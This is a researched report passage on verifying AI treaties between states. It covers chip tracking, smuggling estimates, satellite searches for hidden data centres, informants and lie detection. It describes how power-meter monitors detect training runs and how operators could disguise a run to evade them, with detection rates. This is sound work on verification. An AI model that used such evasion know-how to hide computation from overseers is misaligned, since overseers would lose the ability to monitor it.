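Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. The data centres that Epoch AI has mapped hold only about 15 per cent of the chips, or some three million. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a government with more staff and legal powers could find more.

American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, have tested chip accounting in practice, with poor results. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled compute left no public evidence.

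Trade records show far fewer chips than the estimates suggest. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the price the universities paid, those shipments would contain fewer than 500 chips. C4ADS was tracing smuggling routes and did not try to measure the whole trade, but the hundreds of chips it documented are still far below the estimates of hundreds of thousands.

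Governments could do better under a treaty, because they could demand sales records and inspect buyers. The United States moved in this direction in January 2026, when it began requiring chipmakers to check their customers, and their customers' customers, as part of rules that allow some sales to China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

### How many chips could a state hold back?

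The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the most detailed public estimate. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. The group estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the agreement and did the job well. The group sees an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies within this range.

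Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote part of the scenario, restates the same estimate as the share of existing chips that the two governments could locate. It puts that share at about 98.5 per cent, because most chips are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to many of the others. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo similarly said that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

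These figures are far more optimistic than the 78 per cent that Epoch AI has traced, but they depend on governments using their powers competently. The smuggling record suggests that they are at least plausible. In Plan A, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. All the chips that smugglers took to China through 2025 would be between 0.15 and 0.8 per cent of that total, which is within the AI Futures Project's range. Later smuggling would raise the share, but some of the smuggled chips are probably in data centres that foreign intelligence agencies already know about.

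The AI Futures Project says that its staff disagreed about hidden projects and that more research could improve the estimate a good deal. The result also depends on when the cheating starts. A state that expected a treaty several years in advance would have more time to set chips aside and would face weaker controls while doing so.

### Watching known data centres

A state that could not hide its chips might do forbidden work in a declared data centre. Satellites are little help in detecting this, because a building looks the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI says only that Google DeepMind "possibly" uses the Omaha site. It also warns, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it, or how much.

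Inspectors can have the owner switch off the most suspicious sites, since it is easy to check that a building is drawing no power. For sites that stay on, Koopmanschap and Barten list cameras, resident inspectors, devices on the chips and reruns of declared work as possible checks. Some of these checks would expose commercial or military secrets. A power meter on the supply cable would reveal less and would not require inspectors to trust equipment the owner controls.

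In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether such a meter could detect training. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, in a cycle that takes about a second. Power use is high during the calculation and drops during the exchange, so the site's demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering customers' requests also makes power use fluctuate, but without a steady rhythm.

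The rhythm drifts because one overheated or faulty chip slows all the others. This makes a simple test for a fixed frequency unreliable. In simulations, it detected 98 per cent of training runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23 per cent when it wandered by 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues instead borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Their software cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how far each frequency stands out in each piece. It then looks for the highest-scoring path from the first piece to the last. A path gains points for following frequencies that stand out and loses points for jumping between them. A training run scores well because its rhythm stands out in every piece and moves slowly, whereas random peaks are scattered.

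This software detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them and the meter took at least two readings a second. Its false-alarm rate was 1 per cent for each five-minute period. A day contains 288 such periods, so every innocent site would produce about three false alarms a day. The team therefore also combined the readings from a whole day, and set the false-alarm rate at 0.1 per cent for each run.

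Kimpson and colleagues then simulated operators who knew how the software worked and tried to defeat it. The most successful disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but the day-long test still caught at least 87 per cent of runs, about half of them within the first hour. Nearly all the rest would have escaped however long the meter ran. In small experiments with a real language model, an operator using the disguise needed 93 per cent more compute to train the model equally well.

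These are good results, but the power readings came from a computer model of a data centre. The training part of the model is based on published measurements, but the team had to construct the part for customer requests. The software also detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so other repetitive computing jobs can set it off. A test with an outside meter at a real data centre would be much stronger evidence.

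A meter is less useful for measuring how much computing has taken place. A companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), calculates the largest amount of work that could be hidden from a measurement of total energy use, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full capacity. In the worst case, the fraction was 1.16. It can exceed one because capacity is measured in the number format that the operator declares, and chips work faster in some other formats. The energy needed for each calculation also varies widely, so the same amount of electricity can power very different amounts of work.

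The worst case may be impossible in practice, but the team's measurements on real chips showed that an operator could hide at least 41% of capacity. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%. A power meter would therefore suit a ban on large training runs better than a cap on total computing.

A state could also openly turn its declared chips to forbidden work, a breakout like Iraq's plan to seize its safeguarded reactor fuel. A meter could reveal the change within hours but could not stop it.

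### Finding a site that nobody has declared

Power meters work only where somebody has installed them. Epoch AI finds other data centres through news reports, company documents and existing databases, then uses building permits and satellite images to confirm what is there. It estimates a site's power from the size and number of its cooling units, an estimate that can be wrong by a factor of two, according to TechSpot. Epoch AI told 404 Media that it may miss sites below 100 megawatts, which could together hold a lot of compute.

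A search that does not depend on news reports might find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites were in the sample or how often the classifier raised false alarms, and they acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis. The test also used sites whose purpose people already knew, which is easier than searching a whole country.

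Data centres below about 10 megawatts should be harder to detect, because their cooling equipment is more ordinary. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of three sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
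| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of ordinary businesses |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of tall towers beside a small building is suspicious. But 3 per cent of a million small buildings is 30,000, so analysts would also have to judge the size and type of the towers. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers, and one with 100 has the same kind of air-conditioning as 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

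Electricity records do not reliably distinguish data centres from other large power users. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. According to a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An intelligence agency could examine the larger ones individually, but probably not the rest. It would also need help from the power companies, which a rival state would not allow.

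The discussion so far assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out that a state is deliberately hiding a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger would be difficult to conceal. They add that how much a state could conceal is very uncertain, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public researchers do not know about.

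### Combining several weak methods

A state searching for a hidden project would use several methods at once. Suppose that satellites have a 50 per cent chance of finding it, chip records 40 per cent and informers 30 per cent. If the methods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 79 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for satellites alone.

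The chance of detection grows over time in the same way. If the searchers have a 20 per cent chance of finding the project each year, they have a 67 per cent chance of finding it within five years, because the chance that it stays hidden throughout is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent.

Both calculations are probably too optimistic, because a state that is hiding something tries to defeat every detection method at once. The same security service would vet the staff, arrange the purchases and plan the buildings, so if it is competent, every method becomes weaker. Searchers can also make a single mistake that affects all their evidence, as American analysts did when they assumed that Iraq would use centrifuges.

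A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of all hidden projects are careless and half are careful. The three methods have a 90, 75 and 55 per cent chance of detecting a careless project, but only a 10, 5 and 5 per cent chance of detecting a careful one. Each method's average detection rate is still 50, 40 or 30 per cent, as before. Together, the methods would find 99 per cent of the careless projects and 19 per cent of the careful ones. That is 59 per cent of all hidden projects, compared with 79 per cent in the original example.

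The same applies over time. Suppose the yearly chance of discovery is 38 per cent for a careless project and 2 per cent for a careful one, which again averages 20 per cent. After five years, searchers would have found 91 per cent of the careless projects but only 10 per cent of the careful ones, or about half of the total. A project still hidden after several years is also more likely to be a careful one, so a long period without discoveries is less reassuring than it seems.

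These probabilities are all invented, because nobody has a record of searches for hidden AI projects from which to calculate real ones. But the pattern should hold for any search where the other side is trying to deceive the searcher. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellite images and power records are independent kinds of evidence. The physical signals are independent, but both kinds of evidence may still fail for the same reason.

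### How far could a hidden project get?

Failing to detect a hidden project matters less if the project makes slow progress. In the branch of Plan A in which China cheats, its hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's compute. About half of the world's compute then goes to AI research, so lawful researchers have 200 times as much as the hidden project. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to produce AI that would give its owner a decisive military advantage.

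The calculation assumes that compute is a main driver of AI progress. Researchers use compute to train models and to test new ideas, so a project with few chips can test fewer ideas. If inspectors were tracking all new chips, a hidden project also could not replace or add to its own, and its share of the world's compute would shrink every year.

A hidden project might still catch up by using other people's discoveries. Plan A makes this easier, because it requires companies to publish their research so that outsiders can check its safety. To limit this, the AI Futures Project proposes that regulators steer companies towards improving their models with more chips, which can't spread to a hidden project the way algorithms can. The plan therefore depends on governments controlling the direction of research as well as the location of hardware. The direction of research would be harder to verify,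 because developing a new algorithm might take only a few researchers and a small computer.

Critics of the plan worry most about a breakthrough that allows training with far less compute. One reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that sudden improvements that work with much less compute than the leading models use have been rare, but would become a greater concern if much more effort went into looking for them. The plan itself gives a reason to expect that effort, because it has millions or even billions of AI systems working at the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s. If even a few of them worked on reducing the compute needed for training, the past rate of breakthroughs would be a poor guide.

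A hidden project is also less likely to be found if it finishes quickly. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year, searchers would have an 89 per cent chance of finding a project that needed ten years, but only a 36 per cent chance if a breakthrough cut the time to two years. They would also have less time to respond through diplomacy or sabotage.

The hidden project in Plan A would be large enough that searchers would have a reasonable chance of finding it. At one megawatt per thousand H100-equivalents, it would draw 500 megawatts, about twice as much as Google's site in Omaha. The AI Futures Project's estimate of how many chips China could divert excludes the chance that someone would later find them in use. In the scenario, new technology such as lie detectors makes it very unlikely that any hidden project still exists by 2040. Kokotajlo's group thinks searchers would very probably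 find a project this large even without such technology, though with less confidence.

### The shrinking window

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little over time, so nuclear inspectors can look for roughly the same quantity every year. But the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as researchers find better training methods. Suppose that a dangerous model needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, which would fill a very large data centre, and that the requirement halves every year. It would fall to 10,000 after a little over three years, to 1,000 after nearly seven, and after ten to 100, which would fit in a shipping container.

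Some proposed treaties set limits that small sites could break. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 chip working at 40 per cent of its rated 8-bit speed performs about 7 × 10¹⁹ calculations a day. A state would need about 100,000 of these chips, which would be hard to hide, to reach 10²⁷ in five months, but only about 100 to reach 10²⁴. A lower limit gives more protection against dangerous models but is much harder to verify. The proposal with the lowest limit would require monitoring of every cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, which is far below the size that satellites can identify.

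More efficient chips make a large AI project easier to hide, because they do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to grow to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028 while its power rises only to 395 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data centre holds about 8,000 H100-equivalents at the site's present efficiency and would hold about 23,000 at the efficiency expected in 2028. If satellites still missed everything below 10 megawatts, they would miss sites with almost three times as much compute.

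Developers may also have less need to keep all their chips in one place. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reported in February that Google DeepMind had cut the data that distant data centres must exchange during training by a factor of about 100. It noted that many proposals for controlling AI assume that training needs one huge site. Decentralised training, which spreads the work across sites, has not yet caught up with the usual method. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten put the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models, and that run still used specialised AI chips.

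Ordinary phones and computers are not a serious alternative for now. The AI Futures Project estimates that a state would need to link 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, which it could hardly do in secret. But the group says this could change if production of consumer devices roughly doubled. Governments might then have to limit production or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI.

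Astral Codex Ten concludes that if a university's computers could eventually handle training, the two countries could no longer check each other's compliance, because anyone might be hiding a few machines. Plan A therefore treats verification as a way to gain a decade or two to make AI safe. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether limits on research could slow the fall in compute requirements, but they have not estimated how much time this would gain.

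## Would watching people reveal what satellites miss?

If dangerous AI models come to need less compute, satellites will have less to photograph at hidden projects. Those projects will still need people who know what they are building, and any of those people might talk. Informants exposed more hidden weapons programmes than inspectors or satellites did, so a state that suspects a rival of running a secret AI project will want informants.

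### Spies, whistleblowers and interviews

A spy stays in the job and reports secretly to a foreign government. A defector leaves before reporting, as the scientists who exposed the Soviet organisation Biopreparat did, and can describe the programme only up to the day they left. Whistleblowers act because they object to what they see, and may go to a newspaper or an international body instead of a foreign service. They can be punished severely even in a democracy. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper photographs from inside an Israeli nuclear weapons plant in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

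AI projects may employ unusually many people with a reason to talk. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, observes that many potential sources have doubts about their own AI work. Mulligan, a former CIA officer writing in the agency's journal, thinks fear of AI itself would motivate some of them more than loyalty to either side.

Inspectors can also question people who have not come forward. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that interviews and whistleblower programmes would probably be effective, because they have strong precedents and can check many kinds of claim. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would use both to enforce limits on AI research, little of which satellites can see. *Article IX* of the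 draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that inspectors could track the jobs and whereabouts of relevant researchers and place auditors inside some organisations.

The precedents are mixed. Before the 2003 war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview anyone in private. By 7 March they had asked 38 people, and only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Many wanted a witness or a tape recorder in the room, presumably so that they could show the security services what they had said. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 interviews with experts, finds that researchers have not yet examined many such practical questions in detail.

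The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, when 1,000 people know, and 5 per cent when 50 know. A hidden AI project might be nearer the smaller number. The notes to *Article IX* cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of compute to develop a leading model. A foreign agency could follow each of 150 people, but a security service could also guard them all. If AI systems take over more of the research, even fewer people will need to know.

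### Citizens as inspectors

In the 1950s some supporters of disarmament hoped to recruit the whole population as informants. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, called this "inspection by the people". Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia, estimated that building 200 to 400 large missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. One defector among so many workers could reveal the project. He wanted the treaty to make reporting violations a legal duty, and he wanted inspectors to explain on radio and television what to look for. Citizens would write to the inspectors by ordinary post. The inspectors would constantly mail themselves test letters from around the country. If any went missing or arrived opened, the inspectors would know that the government was interfering.

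In a six-country poll for Melman's study, the share of people who said they would report a secret weapons project in their own country ranged from 50 per cent in Britain to 83 per cent in Japan. Reporting a project is much harder than telling a pollster you would, but Melman thought it would be a great help even if only half as many people actually did so. A more serious problem was the Soviet Union, the country that American inspectors would most have wanted to search. Nobody could run such a poll there, and Melman doubted that its citizens would be of much help.

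Interest faded in the 1960s and returned after the Cold War. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat 1993) gave the idea its present name. Joseph Rotblat was a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb and later campaigned against nuclear weapons. He thought technical methods could verify cuts down to a few per cent of existing arsenals but not a complete ban, under which even a few hidden bombs would give a state great power. He therefore proposed that citizens have a duty to report violations, and that scientists keep a register of specialists and notice when one changed jobs or stopped publishing.

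Rotblat's answer to the problem of dictatorships was that a ruler who refused to join the treaty would attract suspicion and sanctions, while one who joined would have to let inspectors open offices where citizens could report violations. But these offices would be of little use if the police photographed everyone who went in.

The law is another obstacle, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014). An American who passes on defence secrets can go to prison for ten years. Russia's 2012 treason law covers help to international organisations that is directed against Russian security, and China defines state secrets very broadly. A treaty could require its members to change such laws, but the Initiative's working group concluded that governments would insist on excluding anyone who disclosed classified information, which would exclude nearly everyone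 who works on a secret weapon. The group instead redefined societal verification as the use of information that people already share, without asking them to become whistleblowers or amateur spies.

Governments did not accept the older version even in negotiations for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, where it should have been easiest because no nuclear-armed state took part. The negotiators did not agree to a proposed "Rotblat clause" to protect citizens who report violations, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop. Since Rotblat wrote, a small community of independent analysts, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, has begun studying satellite images and public documents. The workshop report warns that they tend to look at countries their own governments already worry about.

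In the 2010s the US State Department took an interest in having ordinary people help verify arms agreements. In a 2012 speech Rose Gottemoeller, the New START negotiator, pointed to a contest in which teams had to find ten red balloons moored around the United States. The winners used social networks to find them all in under nine hours. She suggested that a country might one day enlist its citizens and their phones to help prove that it was hiding nothing, and that the motion sensors in tablets might together detect a nuclear test.

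The department also paid for experiments with software. Holden and Holliday describe a project in which Sandia National Laboratories and the company Recorded Future analysed news and social media in several languages, using real events as stand-ins for treaty violations. One was an outbreak of bird flu in China in 2013, which was first reported on social media. But neither the balloons nor the bird flu is a good test of finding a weapons laboratory. Anyone could see the balloons, and the outbreak put people in hospital. Far fewer people can see inside a guarded laboratory, and they risk prison if they talk.

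An open invitation to report would also bring in many false reports, some of them honest mistakes and others planted to waste the inspectors' time. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, suggested a filter modelled on the European Commission on Human Rights, which had rejected about 95 per cent of 4,600 applications without asking the accused government to comment. The authority would pass each report to a rival state, which would compare it with its own intelligence. If the report still looked serious, the accused state would have to explain itself, and would face sanctions only if it could not. This would prevent many needless quarrels. But a detailed report can identify its author, so every office that handles it adds to the informant's danger.

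### What AI could notice

AI can link a name in a scientific paper to a patent, a job advertisement and a conference list, in any common language, so it could run Rotblat's register of specialists automatically. Rotblat also suggested looking for institutes that recruit more young scientists than their declared work needs, or that buy unusual amounts of certain equipment.

Scientists' silence about a subject can reveal that it has become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that their research had been classified, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a Soviet bomb.

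Flerov knew a small field well, whereas AI research is large and people leave it for many reasons. If 1,000 of a country's 20,000 AI researchers stopped publishing each year because they retired, changed careers or joined a company that keeps its work private, a hidden project that recruited 100 more would account for only one-eleventh of those who stopped. It is more useful to search for groups, such as 30 people from two laboratories who all stop publishing in the same spring. AI makes such comparisons easy, but a state that expects them can spread its recruitment over several years. It can also keep publishing minor papers under the missing researchers' names, which language models have made much easier.

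Deception also affects intercepted messages and informants. Mulligan imagines a state that produces ten fake telephone calls for every genuine one of intelligence value. A human source could help identify the genuine calls, but informants can lie too. The Iraqi defector Curveball misled American intelligence without language models, which can help informants invent consistent stories and forge supporting documents.

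### The host's own cameras

In most countries, the densest sensor networks belong to the government or to companies that must obey it. A government will not use these networks to reveal its own secret projects, and it can use them to find people who try to. More domestic surveillance may therefore make a country harder for its rivals to understand.

China's campaign against CIA sources shows how much a security service can achieve. According to Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, Chinese officials discovered in 2010 that the CIA had recruited sources in their armed forces, Communist Party and intelligence services. They destroyed the network within about two years. DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017), which summarises a New York Times investigation, says that China killed or imprisoned as many as 20 people. Citizen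 Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications system* (2022) cites a later report that more than two dozen died.

American investigators disagreed about the cause. Goldman's *Ex-CIA Officer Suspected of Compromising Chinese Informants is Arrested* reported that some blamed a traitor and others blamed a breach of the CIA's secret communications. Both may have played a part. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, received hundreds of thousands of dollars from China, according to court documents, but Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) found that his betrayal could not explain all the losses. The CIA had been exchanging messages with its sources through disguised websites. Iran discovered a flaw in the system and probably told China. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto,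 later found that the websites were easy to identify.

Neither cause involved cameras or AI, so the case is only indirect evidence about modern surveillance. But it shows that a government can lose most of its sources in a country at once, because they share handlers and equipment. A treaty that relied on spies for verification could lose its means of verification just as suddenly.

Mulligan writes that AI adds to the danger because cameras and face recognition can now do much of the work of following a trained intelligence officer. This used to take several teams with vehicles, which only the most capable security services could afford. If an officer passes a stranger in the street, software can flag a possible handover, identify the stranger and start watching that person too. Investigators can also go back through stored footage, which may show an informant collecting a hidden package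 a week after an officer left it.

Surveillance still has limits. So many people drop paper cups in the street every day that Mulligan doubts any system could tell which one contains a memory card. A security service can check every cup that a known foreign officer drops, but not everybody's, so spies who haven't been identified have a much better chance of avoiding detection. Informants can also wait to pass on information until they are abroad, unless their government stops them from travelling. A state that records its whole population also creates a database that its rivals may steal. China used stolen data to identify CIA officers in other countries.

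Fear of being caught may protect a secret better than arrests do. In the earlier example with 1,000 people, if surveillance cut each person's yearly chance of reporting from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one report in a year would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. Mulligan expects human sources to become more valuable as AI makes other intelligence cheap. That seems right, but they will also become scarcer in the countries where a rival most needs them.

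### Sharing the data by treaty

A treaty could try to make the host country's surveillance useful to inspectors. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes an agreement in which each country regulates its own AI companies and every other country can check the results. Checks for hidden projects could go further and include AI specialists' travel, employment and telephone records.

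It would be hard to falsify one such record without falsifying the others. If a researcher is supposedly teaching in Wuhan but actually works at a secret site, the university's payroll, the researcher's phone and the railway's ticket records all have to match the cover story. Doing this for 100 people over several years would take a lot of work and create many chances for error. But a government that controls all the systems can coordinate the false records, and security services already build false identities for their spies.

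Inspectors could make cheating harder by borrowing a rule from New START, which required the host to declare its warheads before it knew which missile inspectors would choose. A government could hand over sealed copies of its records every day, and inspectors would later open a random selection. The government could then no longer rewrite old records to answer a new question, though it could still enter false ones at the start. Inspectors could also adapt Melman's test letters by sending a colleague along a random route and checking whether the shared camera footage shows the journey.

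No such test would reveal a site where the host had installed no cameras or hadn't declared the ones it installed. Inspectors could also endanger their sources by asking questions. If they suddenly ask for the records of one obscure institute, the host will wonder who told them about it. To hide which institutes they suspect, they would have to ask constantly about many innocent ones too.

### Could AI tell who is lying?

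A reliable lie detector would remove much of the need for informants, because inspectors could ask scientists and officials whether they knew of a hidden project. Plan A assumes that such technology will exist. Mulligan suggests using it to check informants, and cites a 2025 system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, using their facial movements, gaze and head position. He expects it to be less accurate in the field.

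Other measured results are much lower. People in experiments do little better than guessing at spotting lies. The Toulouse School of Economics' *What lies beneath* describes a language model, trained on written statements, that did better than people but was right only about two-thirds of the time. The older polygraph, which records pulse, breathing and sweating, also wrongly flags many people when few are guilty. In 2003 the US National Research Council calculated that a polygraph test set to catch 8 of 10 spies among 10,000 employees would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

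Even a test with 98 per cent accuracy would give inspectors more false accusations than true ones. If they interviewed 1,000 researchers, 10 of whom were hiding something, the test would catch all or nearly all of the 10 and wrongly flag about 20 others. At 67 per cent accuracy, it would catch about 7 and wrongly flag about 327. The Toulouse researchers also warn that people may accuse others more readily when they can leave the judgement to an algorithm.

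A weak lie-detection test could still help compare whole organisations. At a laboratory with 500 honest staff, a test that is 67 per cent accurate would flag about 165 people. At a second laboratory of the same size where 100 staff were lying, it would flag about 199, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Inspectors could then search the second laboratory without accusing anyone in particular. But they would need to know the test's normal error rate for that country and language. The host could also coach the liars, or frighten honest staff at every laboratory so that all the scores looked bad.

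Even a perfect lie detector could only establish what people believe. In Melman's day, many American factory workers made parts without knowing their purpose, and a state can organise a secret project in the same way. A technician who thinks a data centre is used for weather forecasting will say so sincerely. Inspectors would have to question the few people who know the truth, and the host state would have a strong reason to prevent that.

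Lie detection might be most useful to a government that has nothing to hide. In early 2003 Iraqi scientists truthfully said that their country's weapons programmes had ended, but American officials did not believe them. A test that both governments trusted could have supported the scientists' account, if Iraq had let them take it in private.

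## Why do states refuse monitoring, and can it be made to reveal less?

In the late 1990s Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had given up its weapons programmes. According to Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, it was hiding how Saddam Hussein was protected. Senior American officials thought it was still hiding weapons work. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to search his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. They also wanted access to the security service that guarded him, because it had concealed the weapons. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

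Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists, think arms control is rare in general because of the transparency-security trade-off, in which the access that proves a state's compliance also exposes its weaknesses. Rivals who build up their forces at the same rate often end up no safer, so both could save money by agreeing not to. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat, but a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked, if doing so didn't also reveal its weaknesses.

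### Too little access and too much

Coe and Vaynman model the argument mathematically. In their model, one country could secretly build a new weapon, and its rival offers it a reward, such as an end to sanctions, for not doing so. The country loses the reward if the rival catches it building the weapon, or if the weapon works and everyone finds out.

Suppose that the reward is worth 20 and the weapon would be worth 100. A secret programme costs 2 and has a 10 per cent chance of success before the next check. The expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 100 − 2, or 8. If monitoring detects an unfinished programme with probability *d*, the chance of losing the reward is 0.1 + 0.9*d*. Cheating doesn't pay as long as 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*) is at least 8, which requires a detection probability of at least 33 per cent. If the programme had a 20 per cent chance of success, the gain from cheating would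 rise to 18 and the required detection probability to 88 per cent. (These sums leave out the model's discount for future gains.)

More access raises the chance of detection, but it also shows the rival where to aim. Beyond some point, the rival would gain more by using what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. Suppose this happens once access gives a 50 per cent chance of detection. In the first example, any level of access that gives between 33 and 50 per cent would satisfy both countries. In the second, no level would, because the required minimum of 88 per cent is above that limit.

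The model implies that a deal would always be possible, even over a decisive weapon, if access revealed nothing except compliance. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of cheating immediately and could respond as well as it could have without a deal. This assumes that monitoring rarely raises false alarms, since a country has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway. The trade-off also disappears if a rival can see enough from outside, as when satellites counted missile silos in the 1970s.

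### What governments were afraid of showing

In 1922 and 1930 the main naval powers agreed to limit their large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about a new one. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because civilian factories and reservists could quickly switch to military work and outsiders could not easily tell civilian activity from military.

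Inspections could have helped, and Britain and France thought the victors' close supervision of Germany's disarmament after the First World War had worked. But Britain did not want inspectors at home, because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". France was relying on a British promise of help against Germany, and an inspection would have shown how little help Britain could give. The United States worried that inspections would reveal its defences in the Philippines to Japan.

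Cold War negotiators reduced this problem in the INF Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting missile sites "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms at their own most secret factories. They settled for narrower rules, including the use of the scanner at Votkinsk, which could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders decided that military secrecy was mostly hiding the military's own waste and incompetence.

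Coe and Vaynman draw partly on private documents, which are good evidence that officials worried about exposure but weaker evidence that this worry decided the outcome. They argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. But the United States invaded even though the inspectors who returned before the war had found no revived nuclear programme.

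Political change also helped produce the INF Treaty, because Gorbachev came to power between the failed talks and the successful ones. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two rivals must be open to a deal before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. Vaynman's own later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), finds that leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's summary. The trade-off therefore seems to explain what kind of monitoring states accept better than it explains whether they want an agreement.

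### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and each visit reveals more about unrelated military and economic activity when the technology is widely used.

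| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits checked by satellite, later with inspections | Warships, tanks and aircraft: limits checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology and spacecraft: almost no agreements |

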